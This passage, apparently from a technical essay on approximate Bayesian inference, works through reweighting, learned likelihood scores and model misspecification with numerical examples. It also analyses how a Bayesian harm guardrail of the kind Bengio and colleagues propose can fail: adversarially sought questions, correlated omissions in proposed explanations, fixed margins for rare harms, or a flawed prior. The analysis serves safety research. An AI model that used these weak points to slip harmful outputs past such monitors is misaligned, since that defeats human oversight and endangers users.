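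1. The Explainer proposes a few hidden statements that bear on the question, such as the steps of a possible proof.
2. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the program samples whether it is true or false.
3. The Predictor estimates the probability of y given those truth values. The program repeats the process and averages the results.

Extra computation can help when the Predictor is better at small steps than at the whole question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pump is making a noise and we want to know whether it will fail this week. The probability of failure is 0.9 if the seal is worn and 0.1 if it is sound. Given the noise, the exact probability that the seal is worn is 0.30, so the right answer is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the Predictor gets all these steps right but would have answered 0.10 directly, averaging over the two possible states of the seal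 corrects the error.

Now suppose the Predictor puts the probability of a worn seal at only 0.05. The average converges to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, and more samples just bring it closer to this wrong answer.

### What reweighting would need

Reweighting could correct the error if a separate model could score each state of the seal. Suppose the prior probability of a worn seal is 0.20, and the noise occurs with probability 0.60 if the seal is worn and 0.35 if it isn't. The scores are then 0.12 for worn and 0.28 for not worn.

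| Seal | Score g | Predictor q | Weight | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | 0.12 | 0.05 | 2.40 | 0.9 |
| Sound | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.295 | 0.1 |

Weighting the failure probabilities gives (0.12 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1)/0.40 = 0.34, as it should. If the failure probabilities were also in doubt, the program could sample whether the pump fails and compute the weights from a joint score for the explanation (the seal) and the answer (whether the pump fails).

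The Explainer's choice of statements needs no separate weight if it doesn't depend on which statements are true, because under the exact posterior, averaging over the truth values of any set of statements gives the same probability of y. The Predictor's probabilities for the truth values multiply to give q, but g is more difficult.

In this design, the exact answer depends on the whole training data set and on every causal model that might explain it. A handful of sentences is far from a complete explanation in the earlier sense, so scoring it would mean summing over everything it leaves out. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a computational device, not an independent source of truth. The Predictor judges the statements that the Explainer proposes.

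Using the Predictor for the score as well would test only whether its answers agree with each other. In the pump example, suppose its prior probability of a worn seal is wrong, at 0.03, but its probabilities of the noise given each kind of seal are right. Its scores are then 0.018 and 0.34, which imply a posterior probability of 0.05, the same as the Predictor's direct answer. Both weights are about 0.36, so the effective sample size is close to its maximum and the answer stays at 0.14.

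A language model can compute a joint score for a question's worked reasoning z and its answer y. It gives a probability to each successive word or word fragment, and the product of these is the probability of z and y together. The reasoning is a hidden variable, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, by Hu and co-authors, treats reasoning this way and trains the model using GFlowNets, which are trained to generate each object with probability proportional to its score.

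If a program samples reasoning from the language model itself, the samples already appear with the right frequency, so a plain average is enough. Weights become useful when another network proposes the reasoning, or when the answer is known and the goal is to find reasoning that would explain it. In both cases, g is the probability that the model would produce the text, so even accurate reweighting may not give the probability that the text is true. The LawZero design tries to avoid confusing these two probabilities by recording most training text as "this person said this" and treating the truth of the claim as a separate hidden variable.

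### Allowing for the error that remains

Bengio and colleagues discuss the gap between the Predictor and the exact posterior but leave measuring it to future work. Their argument for accuracy assumes that, with enough training, the error becomes small on almost all the questions the system will receive. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions. Someone could search for those questions and ask them on purpose, and the paper's guarantees do not cover adversarial questions.

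They suggest a safety margin to allow for the Predictor's error. If the error is at most δ, an answer between l + δ and h − δ means that the exact posterior probability lies between l and h. They also point out that a statement such as "the exact posterior probability is below 1%" is either true or false, so any doubt about it reflects limited computation. The Predictor can estimate the probability of such a statement, but if it has missed a whole class of explanations, it may be confidently wrong about this too.

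A fixed margin doesn't work well for rare harms. If the limit is a probability of 0.001 and δ is 0.002, no answer can be low enough to pass. Sampling alone can't easily make δ small, because even with exact draws from the posterior, a user would need about 3,000 draws with no harm to be 95% confident that the probability of harm is below 0.001.

The paper's guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.001 if the system releases the answer and 0.0005 if it doesn't, a rise of about 0.69 in log-odds. If the Predictor understates both probabilities by half, the estimated rise is still about 0.69. But if it understates only the first by half, an error of just 0.0005, the estimate misses the answer's entire effect.

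The paper's main safety result concerns a different danger, that training produces a Predictor whose errors combine to let a serious harm through. It doesn't cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by limited data or computation. To illustrate why coordinated errors should be rare, Bengio and colleagues imagine a harm that requires a guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

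The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues say that the number is only illustrative. Amortization errors are a good reason not to rely on independence. A network that never generates explanations involving one kind of psychological harm could misjudge all 10,000 turns because of that one omission, without anything coordinating the errors. Bengio and colleagues count such a Predictor as dangerous whatever the origin of its errors. They also concede in an appendix that the argument for rarity weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalizes, such as errors about a mode that seldom appears in training.

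For the same reason, extra computation on each question gives limited protection if it always uses the same proposals. If the proposed explanations all leave out the same harm, ten thousand averages over them will agree with one another and still miss it. Some of the extra computation should go to proposals from other sources, such as the prior or human experts.

### When the score is learned too

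The correction introduces its own error when the likelihood in the weights has to be learned, as in Picchini's epidemic example. He trains the classifier mentioned earlier to distinguish matching pairs of explanations and data from mismatched ones. The data in a matching pair come from a simulation of its explanation. He makes the mismatched pairs by shuffling the data.

Let D be the classifier's probability that a pair is genuine, with equal numbers of each kind. For a perfect classifier,

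D/(1 − D) = (probability of the data given the explanation) / (overall probability of the data)

The denominator on the right is the same for every explanation, so it cancels when we normalize the weights. The weight of a draw is therefore its prior probability times D/(1 − D), divided by q.

This formula magnifies small errors when the classifier is nearly certain. If D should be 0.990 and the classifier gives 0.995, the factor D/(1 − D) rises from 99 to 199, which roughly doubles the weight, so a classifier can be very good at telling the pairs apart and still produce poor weights.

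The weights can't reveal such an error. Suppose a learned score halves the value for explanation 1 in the four-explanation example, from 0.30 to 0.15, and the network draws the explanations with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 as before. With more draws, the probability of A converges to 0.23/0.35 = 0.66 instead of 0.76. The limiting sample efficiency rises from 0.79 to 0.82, because the wrong score happens to agree better with the network's probabilities.

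Picchini's method has another possible source of error. The classifier uses only a summary of the data, made up of means, variances and similar quantities from the fitted proposal. Even a perfect classifier would give the posterior for the summary, which is the same as the posterior for the data only if the summary keeps all the relevant information.

Checking against simulations can catch errors of both kinds because the true explanation is known. Picchini proposes a local version of the rank test that Li and colleagues use. It draws test explanations from a deliberately widened version of the fitted posterior, simulates data from each, and checks whether the method's answers are calibrated on those data. Widening the posterior extends the check somewhat beyond the region to which the method assigns high probability.

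Repeating the whole analysis for every simulated data set would take a lot of computation, so Picchini fits the proposal and classifier once for the neighbourhood and reuses them. This makes the test practical for individual questions, but a good result describes only the average over the neighbourhood. Errors in opposite directions on different data sets can partly cancel in the ranks, and the test would not cover a mode outside the widened region.

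### Correcting towards a wrong model

Even with an exact score and unlimited draws, reweighting only gives the answer implied by g. In the wet-grass example, the model has the sprinkler running on 25% of mornings, which gives a 0.49 probability of rain when the grass is wet. If the sprinkler really runs on 50% of mornings, the correct probability is 0.36. If a network trained on real mornings had learned to answer 0.36, reweighting with the model's scores would move it away from the correct answer, to 0.49.

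The weights can't show whether the network or the model is wrong, but comparing the model's predictions with observations can. This model predicts wet grass on 37.5% of mornings, but the true figure is 53%. The difference would be plain after a few months of records.

The staged workflow can hide this problem. An unusual data set fails the distance check, perhaps because the model doesn't describe it, and moves on to reweighting. If the weights are well behaved, the workflow accepts the result. But the weights resolve only the doubt about the network, and the data are still unusual. In the extreme-value problem, Li and colleagues simulated the test data from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. The reference posteriors show whether the workflow found the model's answer for such data, but not whether the model's narrower prior was sensible. A user should therefore keep the distance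 check's warning with the answer, even after a successful correction.

Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction for the Predictor. They define honesty as fidelity to the Bayesian posterior, which can itself be mistaken if the prior is bad, the data are insufficient or the model class leaves out the truth. Their safety guarantee is relative to that posterior, and whether the posterior gives the relevant hazards enough probability is a separate question. If it gives a real hazard too little, a guardrail that computes the posterior perfectly will still let the harmful action through. More computation can't fix that error, but better data or a better model might.
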